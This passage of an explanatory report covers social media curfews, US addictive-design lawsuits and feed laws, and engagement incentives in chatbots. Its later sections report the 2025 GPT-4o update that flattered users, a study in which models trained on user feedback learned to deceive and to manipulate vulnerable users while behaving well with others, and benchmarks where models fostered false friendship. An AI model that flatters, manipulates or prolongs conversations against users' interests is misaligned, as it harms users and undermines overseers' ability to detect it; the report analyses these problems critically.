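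Some participants switched to laptops, tablets or old phones. Others used social media more just before the 9 p.m. cut-off. Participants often replaced the restricted apps with YouTube, television or games, so their total screen time did not necessarily fall. An hourly limit on social media could have the same result.

Under the 15-minute limit, teenagers rationed their minutes and chose messaging over scrolling, which suggests that a limit can cut the use people value least, even though it applies to all use equally. But it also interrupted revision videos and kept one 16-year-old out of friends' group revision calls. A limit of an hour would leave more room for such uses.

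Many teenagers felt excluded because their friends could still use the apps. This suggests a general limit would be easier to bear than one family's rule, and participants supported restrictions more when they applied to everyone. The American students who would have paid for their whole university to leave TikTok had a similar preference.

The trial had little chance to shape the government's main decision, because the prime minister announced a social media ban for under-16s on 15 June, while Savanta was still interviewing families. In July the government added a curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds. ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026) describes it as voluntary and lasting six hours from midnight, and Reuters' *UK plans default midnight social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds* (2026) reports that it will be on by default. It starts three hours later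 than the trial's curfew, so a teenager who usually stops scrolling at 11.30 p.m. would notice no difference. The improvements in sleep reported in the trial may therefore not occur under the government's curfew.

### Comparing time limits with limits on design

A time limit has a clear advantage over the EU's proposed off switch because it applies whether unwanted use comes from autoplay, ranking or notifications, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. It could also weaken the incentive to make a feed more tempting, because a more tempting feed gains no extra minutes that day from a child who would reach the limit anyway. But the platform would still benefit from keeping other children online for the full hour and bringing all of them back the next day.

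The limit would do little to reduce interruptions, since a child could check an app sixty times a day for a minute each time. Like any cap, it would also restrict use that children don't regret. Parents could make exceptions if the one-hour limit were only a default, as in Virginia's law. But the British parents who could grant extra time often gave in under pressure, so a default would be less reliable for the children who most want to keep scrolling.

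For children, an overnight limit currently has a stronger case than a daily total. It has a specific purpose, families in the British trial found it easier to keep to than the 15-minute limit, and it largely avoids interfering with homework and daytime contact with friends. However, the evidence for it still comes from interviews, and it would not reduce unwanted use in the afternoon.

The KIDS Act could produce better evidence if platforms had to give researchers anonymised usage records with verified ages. The one-hour limit would end at 15, so researchers could compare children just before and just after that birthday. But other restrictions on mini accounts would end on the same day, so the EU would have to lift them at a different age to isolate the effect of the time limit.

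## American jury trials and addictive-feed laws

The KIDS Act would set one rule for the whole EU, whereas Americans have tried to limit engagement-driven design through lawsuits and state laws. Individuals, school districts and state governments sue companies for harm caused by their designs, and state legislatures restrict what platforms may show children. Companies invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech, against both. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child, and a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors.

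### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it hard to sue a platform over what people see there, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A teenager who starves herself after watching videos that promote extreme diets generally can't hold the platform responsible for hosting them.

Plaintiffs treat the app as a manufactured product. In a design-defect claim, they argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing or running it. In both cases, they argue that Section 230 should not apply because the complaint concerns something the company built, such as autoplay.

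Meta's spokesperson told Insurance Journal that this theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230" (*Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). The objection has some force, because an endless feed would not hook anyone if its posts were blank. If all the harm from scrolling comes through other people's posts, a claim about scrolling may really be about those posts.

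The same posts might do less harm in a feed that stopped after twenty of them than in one that never ended. This comparison works well for infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which a company can change without removing any posts. It works less well for recommendations, because choosing which posts to show is close to what a publisher does.

### The Los Angeles trial

The woman in the Los Angeles case, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She sued in July 2023, blaming her compulsive use on infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

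Kaley started watching YouTube at 6. Reports differ on whether she joined Instagram at 9 or 11, both below its minimum age of 13. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) recounts her testimony that she ran to the school bathroom to check the "likes" on her posts, and found it hard to concentrate in class because she wanted to be on her feeds. This testimony concerned attention, but her case centred on depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

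Her lawyers used Meta's internal documents to show that the company wanted young users. One said that to succeed with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, children aged 11 were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps. These documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted and knew, but weaker evidence of unwanted use, since children also return to things they enjoy. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point on the witness stand when he asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One answer, from the digital addiction experiment, is that people can keep using an app for longer than they would have chosen in advance.

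The main dispute was over causation. Meta pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse at home and said that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Both companies argued that nobody had proved social media causes mental illness. YouTube also said it was closer to television than to social media. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that YouTube's data showed Kaley had watched an average of about one minute a day of Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since the feature launched in 2020. But Shorts did not exist when she was 6, so this average cannot show how autoplay and recommendations affected her earlier.

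The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, not whether social media was the only or main cause, so abuse at home could also have been a factor. The judge also told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. This legal test is much easier to meet than the one a scientist would apply, because nobody can observe how Kaley's childhood would have gone without infinite scroll. The verdict is about one woman, so it cannot show how much the same features harm other users.

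After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies, according to CPR's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owed $4.2 million, and 30% to YouTube, which owed $1.8 million.

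Sums of that size would not make either company redesign an app, but the trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending, and the same award in each would total $12 billion. Other juries could easily decide differently, because the strength of each claim depends on the plaintiff's medical history and use of the apps.

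### Appeals and settlements

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of what she viewed or shared. Kuhl counted social media addiction among the harms and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report that both companies appealed in July. A higher court could still decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment rules out this theory of liability entirely.

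Meta had also asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to stop a separate group of 2,400 lawsuits. In August the court declined to hear the appeal at that stage because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about addictive design (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

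This left Meta facing a federal trial in Oakland against four states, with $1.4 trillion at stake. Meta settled before Zuckerberg could testify there, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (26 August 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports a settlement with 47 states, in which Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states.

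The settlement is far larger than the Los Angeles award, but it sets no precedent on design. The trial also concerned claims that Meta had hidden harms to young people. A state can pursue such claims without proving that any one feature is defective.

Meta settled again on 30 October, this time with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case. The deal came during jury selection and left Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner, but they keep juries and judges from deciding the legal question.

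A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict, but that case is less relevant to attention. It concerned sexual predators and misleading statements about safety, and did not depend on whether Meta had designed its apps to maximise engagement.

### How California and New York define an addictive feed

California's SB 976 and New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, restrict feeds directly, so nobody has to prove that a feed injured a particular child. In 2025, Virginia passed a time limit for minors on social media.

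| | California | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| What requires a parent's consent | A personalised feed | A personalised feed | More than an hour a day on an app |
| Restricted notifications | Midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours | Midnight to 6 a.m. | None |
| How platforms establish age | Actual knowledge until the end of 2026, then age checks | Certified age checks | Reasonable methods, such as asking for a date of birth |
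| Position in December 2026 | Judge refused to block the feed rule in August | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027; lawsuit pending | Court order prevents enforcement |

California defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises users' posts based, even in part, on information about the user or the user's device. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, New York's similar definition covers feeds based on a user's past interactions or on information persistently associated with the user or device. It excludes search results, private messages and material the user has expressly asked for. Posts from accounts a child has chosen to follow are also generally allowed.

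New York's rules apply to a platform if its users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) notes that if parents refuse consent, the platform must still offer their child the service without the personalised feed. This prevents companies from pressuring parents by making them choose between the full app and nothing.

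California's law goes further in some respects. Even when a parent allows a personalised feed, the law limits it to an hour a day by default. It also makes children's accounts private and hides "like" counts by default. Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's rule on notifications in December 2024, partly because other kinds of apps could still have sent alerts at the same hours.

New York lets companies check ages by estimating them from a selfie, inferring them from information such as a verified email address, or checking an official document, but they must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification. An accredited tester must certify each method every year. A method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, but the limit rises to 15% for 17-year-olds. Children mistaken for adults could get the adult feed. The testing partly addresses the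 problem with the KIDS Act's time limits, because regulators would see how often the checks fail as well as whether a company has installed them.

### What the definitions miss

Both laws use personalisation as a stand-in for engagement optimisation, but a feed can have one without the other. A platform could rank posts by how long people in general watch them and show every child the same list. This feed would optimise for engagement but fall outside the laws' definitions, because it would not use personal information. A feed that predicted which posts a particular child would later call worthwhile could fall within the definitions, because it would use that child's history.

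New York's exception for express requests leaves more room for the feeds described earlier that follow users' instructions. A platform could show woodworking videos to a teenager who asked for them, provided it didn't also use past behaviour to decide which ones would hold the teenager's attention.

Neither law bans infinite scroll, so a chronological feed could still be endless. The chronological feeds tested on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 reduced time spent on those platforms, but the participants were adults, and the experiment did not measure concentration or unwanted use.

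The laws' effects will also depend on parents, because a child can get the personalised feed back as soon as a parent consents. Parents may consent just to end an argument. Nobody yet knows how many will, but parents in the British trial often gave in to requests for extra time, which gives some reason for caution.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

How much evidence a state needs to defend an addictive-feed law depends largely on how a court classifies the law. If it restricts speech because of its content, the state must show that it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means, a test few laws pass. If it restricts speech regardless of content, the state needs a substantial purpose and must avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. If it restricts only conduct, the state needs only a reasonable basis.

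The companies argue that feeds are speech. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects platforms when they compile and organise other people's posts. Meta (2025) argues in its complaint against SB 976 that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of technology companies, compares the feeds to the work of editors, cable operators and parade organisers. A newspaper editor also chooses articles in the hope that people will read them, and the First Amendment still protects the paper.

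But the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online and ignore any independent standards for content. Engagement-based ranking resembles this description. When X multiplies the probability of a reply by a weight, the company expresses no opinion about the post, although it does decide how much replies count.

NetChoice sued over SB 976 on behalf of its members, and the Ninth Circuit ruled on the case in September 2025. The court left open whether personalised feeds are speech, reasoning that some algorithms may express a company's views while others may not, depending on how each one works. NetChoice had not shown that the feed restrictions were unconstitutional in enough cases to strike them down altogether. It also could not challenge them on behalf of individual companies, because a court would need evidence from each about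 its own algorithm.

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that the court found the rule on "like" counts probably unconstitutional. The rule restricted content because it hid a particular piece of information. It was also one of the few defaults whose effect is known, from Meta's own figures on hidden "like" counts. A limit with good evidence behind it can therefore fail in court while a less tested one survives.

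Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal (2025), a legal newspaper. In August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rule for them. He reasoned that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of users' own interests and so isn't the company's speech, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.

The mirror comparison fits a feed that only predicts clicks, but most real feeds combine several kinds of decision. A platform that demotes insults or breaks up runs of sad videos is applying its own standards, which is closer to editing. If courts follow Davila's reasoning, a company could strengthen its claim to protection by adding more of its own judgements about content. Courts could also treat click prediction and content standards separately, letting a state restrict the use of a child's behaviour without restricting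 the company's standards.

The speech argument creates a difficulty for companies in the liability cases, where they say Section 230 protects them because any harm came from other people's content. If a feed is the company's own speech, that protection may not apply. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reached this conclusion in 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended videos of a choking challenge. The companies can reply that the positions are compatible, because Congress passed Section 230 to protect publishers' decisions about other people's material, and those decisions can also be expressive.

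### The rights of teenagers and adults

Civil-liberties groups focus on the people who use the feeds. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) presents the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument in Meta's case that SB 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive speech from other users. Recommendations help people find posts they would not know to search for. A 16-year-old who doubts her family's religion might discover others like her through a personalised feed, but would be the least able to ask a parent for permission to use it.

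The Supreme Court gave this argument strong support in 2011, when it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It held that minors have substantial free-speech rights and doubted that a state could make those rights depend on parents' consent. It also dismissed the state's research because the studies mostly showed correlations. Most research on short videos and concentration has the same weakness, so a state that had to meet the strictest test would struggle to prove that feeds harm children's attention.

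The states can reply that their feed laws remove no posts. Children can still search, follow accounts and read whatever those accounts publish. The laws therefore impose a smaller burden than a ban would, but they still impose one. In the Twitter audit, adults slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to the newest ones, which suggests that some teenagers would lose something they value.

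Age checks raise a separate objection because they also affect adults. NetChoice sued New York on 23 November 2026, arguing that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and making adults give up some privacy to keep a personalised feed. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) describes the state's safeguards, which include limits on what companies may do with information collected to establish age. These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they can't reassure everyone who wants to read anonymously.

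In *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, NetChoice also argues that New York "doesn't need to replace parents" and should fund law enforcement instead. The first point is a weak objection to this law because parents can allow either restricted feature. The state sets the default, which the companies previously set themselves.

### Virginia's hour and laws on access

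Virginia's law limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changed the limit. It took effect on 1 January 2026. On 27 February, a federal judge blocked enforcement while the case continues, because NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

NetChoice argued on appeal that Virginia's time-limit law "dramatically restricts minors' access" to social media (MediaPost, *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). The state's attorney general answered that social media is "addictive and harmful to children" (MediaPost, *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). Even if the attorney general is right, the limit, like any daily cap, applies to far more than compulsive use.

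The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, refused in August to let the state enforce the limit in the meantime, though its judges were divided, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At an October hearing, one judge saw a "big brother atmosphere" in the law, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

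Courts have not consistently accepted limits on design and rejected limits on access. A court restored an Ohio law requiring parental consent for under-16s to use social media at all, according to ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026). In October the appeals court for Georgia also rejected NetChoice's challenge to that state's restrictions on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Such disagreements between courts make it more likely that the Supreme Court will have to settle the question.

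### Lawsuits and statutes compared

Lawsuits and legislation have both been slow. Kaley's verdict came 32 months after she filed her lawsuit, and the appeals are not finished. New York's governor signed the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, and its rules are due to take effect 31 months later. When a statute takes effect, it applies to every covered platform at once, whereas in litigation each injured person needs a separate claim or a settlement.

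Lawsuits and legislation also require different kinds of proof. Kaley had to show that particular companies had probably contributed to her own injuries, and she could use internal documents as evidence. A legislature can act without proving harm to anyone, but if courts treat the law as a restriction on speech, the state may need stronger evidence about children in general than Kaley needed about herself. Lawsuits can help supply that evidence by making companies disclose their internal research.

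A verdict for damages does not require a company to change its product. Meta can pay Kaley and keep infinite scroll, although the prospect of thousands more claims gives it a reason to reconsider. Settlements can include design changes, but only those the company accepts. The feed laws require a specific change, so they limit engagement optimisation more directly, as long as courts let states enforce them.

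Adults gain little from the lawsuits or the state laws. In principle, an adult could sue over the same features, but the test cases concern people who started using the apps as children, and juries may expect adults to take more responsibility for their own use. The state laws' protections end at 18 or earlier. New York's law could help some adults indirectly, because a platform may not show its personalised feed to anyone until it has established that the person is an adult or has a parent's consent. An adult who declined an age check might therefore get the less personalised feed, unless the platform had already inferred their age from other information.

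## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and developers' own rules on engagement

The feed laws in California and New York restrict how platforms select other people's posts, so they don't cover assistants such as ChatGPT, which write their own replies. For general-purpose chatbots, the most detailed limits on engagement come from the developers themselves. OpenAI broke one of its own rules in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people so heavily.

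### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape the chatbot's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed.

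The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose training scores each answer by its quality plus w times its chance of a thumbs-up, and two separate changes each add 0.6 to w.

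| | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Score with one change | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.58 |

With either change alone, the candid answer scores higher, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no problem. When both changes are made, the flattering answer scores higher because w rises above 1.

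Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some of the staff who specialise in the model's behaviour thought it felt slightly off when they tried it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

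A few testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but its metrics were favourable and OpenAI released it. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had enough warning but lacked a rule for when such a warning should stop a launch. The company has since promised to block launches over such problems, even when the A/B results look good.

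The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Some users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

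In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Flattery that is pleasant once can become tiresome with repetition, which ratings of single answers may miss. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither the company nor the journalists showed that most people disliked the update. Milder flattery might have drawn no complaints.

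The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. In a post that Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding that came with it. The company did not have a default model that validated users less until it introduced GPT-5 in August.

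### Approval, return visits and time spent

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the model towards approval by including the ratings in the reward. The evidence about return visits is less direct. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who received the update in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI has written only that it looks at "usage patterns" in such tests.

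OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen this version over the other candidates partly because of return visits, although these were not part of the reward during training. Choosing among a few models by return visits optimises for them much less strongly than adjusting one model after every answer. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and choosing by return visits each time would keep pushing the model in the same direction.

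None of this establishes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximise the time users spent on it. Its tendency to prolong conversations could have been a by-product of training for approval, if users liked follow-up questions and offers of more help. The published accounts do not include figures on how long conversations lasted or whether people regretted them, so nobody can say how much unwanted use the update caused.

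The most serious harms reported are mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had one during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days the April update was live, and case reports cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, even though it did well on return visits. This weakens the proposal, based on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, to treat return visits as a sign of what people want on reflection.

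### Training on what users do

Chai Research's experiments showed that approval, return visits and time spent can respond very differently to the same training. Irvine and colleagues compared three ways for their second model to choose among the chatbot's draft replies. It could favour replies that would keep the conversation going, replies the user would not ask the chatbot to rewrite, or replies that met both conditions.

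Each version went to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot that sent its replies without this selection.

| Replies chosen because the user would probably… | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

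The method that lengthened conversations most had the least effect on whether users returned. Avoiding replies that users would reject had twice the effect on retention, though it hardly lengthened conversations. A developer could therefore work hard to increase return visits and still truthfully say that it does not optimise for time spent.

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had been active on day 30 without the selection, the best version would have raised the share to about 13%. That version lengthened conversations by 17%, far less than the largest reported gain of 70%.

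Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the effect had not levelled off at 24 million examples. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect many more examples. Selecting replies likely to earn the top rating of four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, perhaps because 84% of rated replies already received that rating.

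Irvine and colleagues also found that slowing each reply by two seconds shortened conversations by about 6%. Outsiders could easily check for such a delay, unlike a change to the reward. But the delay would slow urgent and useful answers as much as idle ones.

Chai's method could choose only among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, but training a model on feedback can teach it new behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) showed that models trained with simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

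Manipulation that affects only vulnerable users would be hard to catch. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and a model manipulates them in half of their conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain one manipulative conversation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The manipulation would also barely change the average rating in an A/B test.

The 2% was a setting in the simulation, so it is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are vulnerable. We also can't learn from simulated users how often real people would reward manipulation with a thumbs-up. Given the study's results, it is still risky to assume that a model behaves well with all users because it behaves well with typical ones. Williams and Carroll found that further safety training and automatic filters helped in some settings and backfired in others.

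Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all. OpenAI finds ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company could train on only the thumbs-down ratings, though people may also press thumbs-down because an honest answer annoyed them.

### The rules developers have written

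OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to adopt goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the document itself (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples of forbidden goals include revenue for OpenAI, but not the time users spend with the models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the rule more broadly, as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

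The rule's effect depends on what counts as "non-beneficial". A two-hour conversation may be what someone planning a move needs, but a nuisance to someone who meant to go to bed. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to know what each person would have chosen before the conversation began.

The rule also leaves a gap for apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. It stops a model from adding its own goals, but the developer of a companion app could instruct the model to keep the user talking. A different rule would have to prevent any resulting harm.

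The most relevant rule, from OpenAI, forbids its models to form any relationship with a user that undermines the person's capacity or desire for human contact, or to escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative. Neither developers nor users can override this. In one of OpenAI's examples, when a user mentions feeling lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say that it wishes it could hold them and that talking to them makes it happy.

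This rule would stop some of the emotional appeals that keep people in a conversation, but a model could follow it and still end every answer with a tempting offer to continue. The rules against sycophancy are weaker, because they are defaults that explicit instructions can change. Under another passage, the model should briefly point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the person's long-term goals, which could help someone who is staying longer than they intended. OpenAI classes it as a guideline, so context can override it even without explicit instructions.

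Anthropic comes closer to the idea of unwanted use in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The company does not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance against a person's genuine interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, while someone who has said they want to improve may be better served by an explanation. This standard is sensible, but a model usually has access only to the conversation and has to guess what the person would endorse.

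OpenAI has also made promises about ChatGPT as a product, writing in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that ChatGPT now encourages users to take breaks during long sessions. These reminders resemble the pop-ups on TikTok and Instagram, but would miss people who make many short visits.

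Commercial targets have continued alongside these promises. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI could reach its target for daily users without lengthening sessions, by giving answers good enough that people came back every day for two minutes. But some users had complained that GPT-5 felt colder than the model it replaced, and the company has since let people choose a friendlier personality. That gives users more control over the chatbot's tone, and it also lets OpenAI recover some of the warmth that brought people back.

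### Advertising in general-purpose chatbots

Advertising gives a company a stronger reason to prolong conversations than a flat monthly subscription does, because each extra message is another chance to show an advertisement. Under a subscription, an extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra money directly.

Suppose that answering a message costs a company 0.2 cents and that advertising earns it 0.5 cents per message. If a user goes from 20 messages a day to 30, the company makes 2 cents a day less from a subscriber but 3 cents more from someone who sees advertisements. Subscriptions still give the company some reason to encourage use, because people who use a chatbot every day are probably less likely to cancel.

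OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users in February 2026. It promised not to let advertisements influence the chatbot's answers and not to optimise for time spent. In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain ad-free, partly because advertising would create an incentive to keep people talking.

The Model Spec's ban on pursuing revenue offers only limited protection because, as OpenAI explains, the document covers the model and not the whole product. The company could keep commercial influence out of every answer and still use advertising income to decide how many notifications to send, or which of two candidate models to release. The April update showed how much the choice of which model to release can matter.

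### Testing whether chatbots follow the rules

Researchers can test whether a chatbot follows some of these rules by sending it prepared prompts and scoring its replies. To test for sycophancy, they can ask it to assess the same essay twice, once as a user who says they love the essay and once as a user who says they hate it. A chatbot that isn't sycophantic should give much the same assessment both times.

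*SpecEval* (2025), which tested how well models follow their developers' written rules, points to significant gaps and gives the GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI published its own tests with its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec and reported that newer models follow the Spec more closely. It acknowledged that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. OpenAI's tests are designed to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each, so they can reveal an obvious breach but not a slight tendency to prolong conversations.

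Anthropic examined real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The programmer Simon Willison quotes these results in a May 2026 post.

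A low average can therefore hide much higher rates on sensitive topics. Real conversations also include situations that test designers might not anticipate. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the percentages depend on the classifier's threshold for flattery.

Flattery and attempts to keep people talking need separate tests, because a developer that tested only for flattery could easily miss false friendship. DarkBench, a benchmark published in 2025, has a "user retention" category with 110 prompts that invite the chatbot to act as a friend. Other AI models judge whether each reply fosters a false sense of friendship. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, did so in 97% of its replies. Sycophancy was the rarest of DarkBench's six behaviours, at 13% on average across the 14 models tested.

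The "user retention" category measures false friendship in a model's replies, not retention itself. No real users took part, so the results do not show that false friendship kept anyone talking for longer. Some people who want a companion may also welcome replies that the benchmark counts as failures.

HumaneBench, released in November 2025 by Building Humane Technology, tests, among other things, whether chatbots respect the user's attention. Nearly all the models tested did poorly on this principle, encouraging more conversation even when users showed signs of unhealthy use, such as chatting for hours.

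The benchmark also tests each model under different instructions. Models scored higher when told to put people's well-being first, but most became actively harmful when told to disregard it. A model's good score therefore does not guarantee that another company's app built on it will behave the same way, because the app's developer writes the instructions.

These benchmarks grade replies to prepared scenarios, but habits form over weeks. In Chai's experiment, the relative gain in retention kept growing over the 30 days, so a test on the first day would have understated it. Short tests are even less informative for chatbots with memory, because an invitation to continue may be much harder to ignore when the chatbot remembers months of the user's worries.

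Simulated users could make the tests longer, but they cannot show whether real people stay longer than they want to. During the A/B tests they already run, developers could ask a random sample of users how much time they plan to spend with the chatbot and compare the answers with the logs. If a new version raised both return visits and the time people spent beyond their plans, the developer would have reason to doubt that people were returning because the chatbot was more useful.

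## Companion chatbots that delay goodbyes, and the laws on them

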